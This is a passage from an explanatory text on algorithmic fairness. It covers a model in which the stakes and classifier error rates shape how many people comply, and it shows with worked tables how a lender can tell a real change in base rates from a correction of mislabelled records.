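The base rate now depends on the classifier's signal, TPR − FPR. An uninformative classifier gives nobody a reason to comply, so only people with negative or zero costs do. Unequal signals can create a base-rate gap between otherwise identical groups. Suppose costs in both groups follow a standard normal distribution and the stakes are 1. If the signal is 0.7 in Group A and 0.4 in Group B, the base rates are 0.76 and 0.66.

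Penn and Patty prove that separation and predictive parity can always hold at the same time in this model, even for imperfect classifiers. The designer first randomises some decisions until both groups have the same true and false positive rates, then sets the stakes for each group so that the same share of each group complies. Because base rates and error rates are then equal across groups, selection rates are equal, so independence also holds.

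This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which apply only when base rates differ. But it may require giving people in different groups different rewards or penalties for the same decision, so Penn and Patty add two criteria. Equal stakes requires r to be the same in both groups, and aligned incentives requires that the classifier not reduce compliance in either group.

The next table adapts their three examples to a signal of 0.6, with normally distributed costs.

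| Mean and standard deviation of costs, A / B | Would comply anyway, A / B | Stakes, A / B | Resulting base rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 / 1 and 1 | 50% / 16% | 0 / 1.67 | 50% |
| 0 and 2 / 1 and 1 | 50% / 16% | 3.33 / 3.33 | 84% |
| 0 and 2 / −1 and 1 | 50% / 84% | −3.33 / −3.33 | 16% |

In the first row, Group B's costs are higher throughout the distribution, so equal stakes would always leave it with a lower base rate. The designer could give Group A positive stakes too, but Group B's stakes would have to be higher. In the second row, strong incentives bring both groups to the same base rate, and all four criteria hold. In the third row, equal stakes can equalise the base rates only by penalising compliance, which reduces compliance in both groups. All four criteria can hold together only if the two cost distributions H cross at a cost of zero or more.

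Penn and Patty cite means-tested benefits and income-scaled fines as existing policies that attach different consequences to the same decision, but they do not argue that unequal stakes are the right remedy. Their proof shows only that suitable stakes exist. To set them, a designer would need to know how costs are distributed in each group, and the algorithm in the model does not observe anyone's cost.

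The model applies to behaviour that people can still change, such as paying taxes or following regulations, but not to a past criminal record or a medical diagnosis.

### A real change or a correction of the records

A sample of new labels can show that the base-rate gap has changed, but not why. For example, the lender whose classifier approves half of each group has records that list 300 of 1,000 Group B applicants as creditworthy. A later sample puts that group's base rate at 0.5. Perhaps more people in Group B have become creditworthy and now resemble those who already were. Or perhaps nobody has changed, and someone has corrected the records of 200 people wrongly listed as not creditworthy.

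| Group B | Original records | After a real change | After a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Group A has a base rate of 0.5, a true positive rate of 0.8, a false positive rate of 0.2 and a selection rate of 0.5 throughout. After a real change, the classifier violates independence and still violates separation. After a correction, it satisfies both. The lender should adjust the classifier after a real change and leave it alone after a correction.

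The selection rate helps to tell the two cases apart, because it rises only if the applicants themselves have changed. The lender can check the rate without any labels.

The resampling method suits a real change of this kind because weighting the four cells leaves the features within each cell unchanged. For the same reason, it can correct a training set from which people were missing at rates that depend only on group and label, but it cannot correct wrong labels. In Group B, 200 of the 700 people whom the original records list as not creditworthy are actually creditworthy. Resampling would change the group's number of negative examples, but about two in seven would still be creditworthy people. The results of Asiaee and Aryan and of Maity and colleagues have the same limit, since wrong labels change who is in each cell.

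Even accurate labels go out of date if people respond to the classifier. A sample collected before the lender introduces a new classifier reflects the incentives under the old one. Retraining on newer data may change the signal and therefore the share of people who choose to comply.
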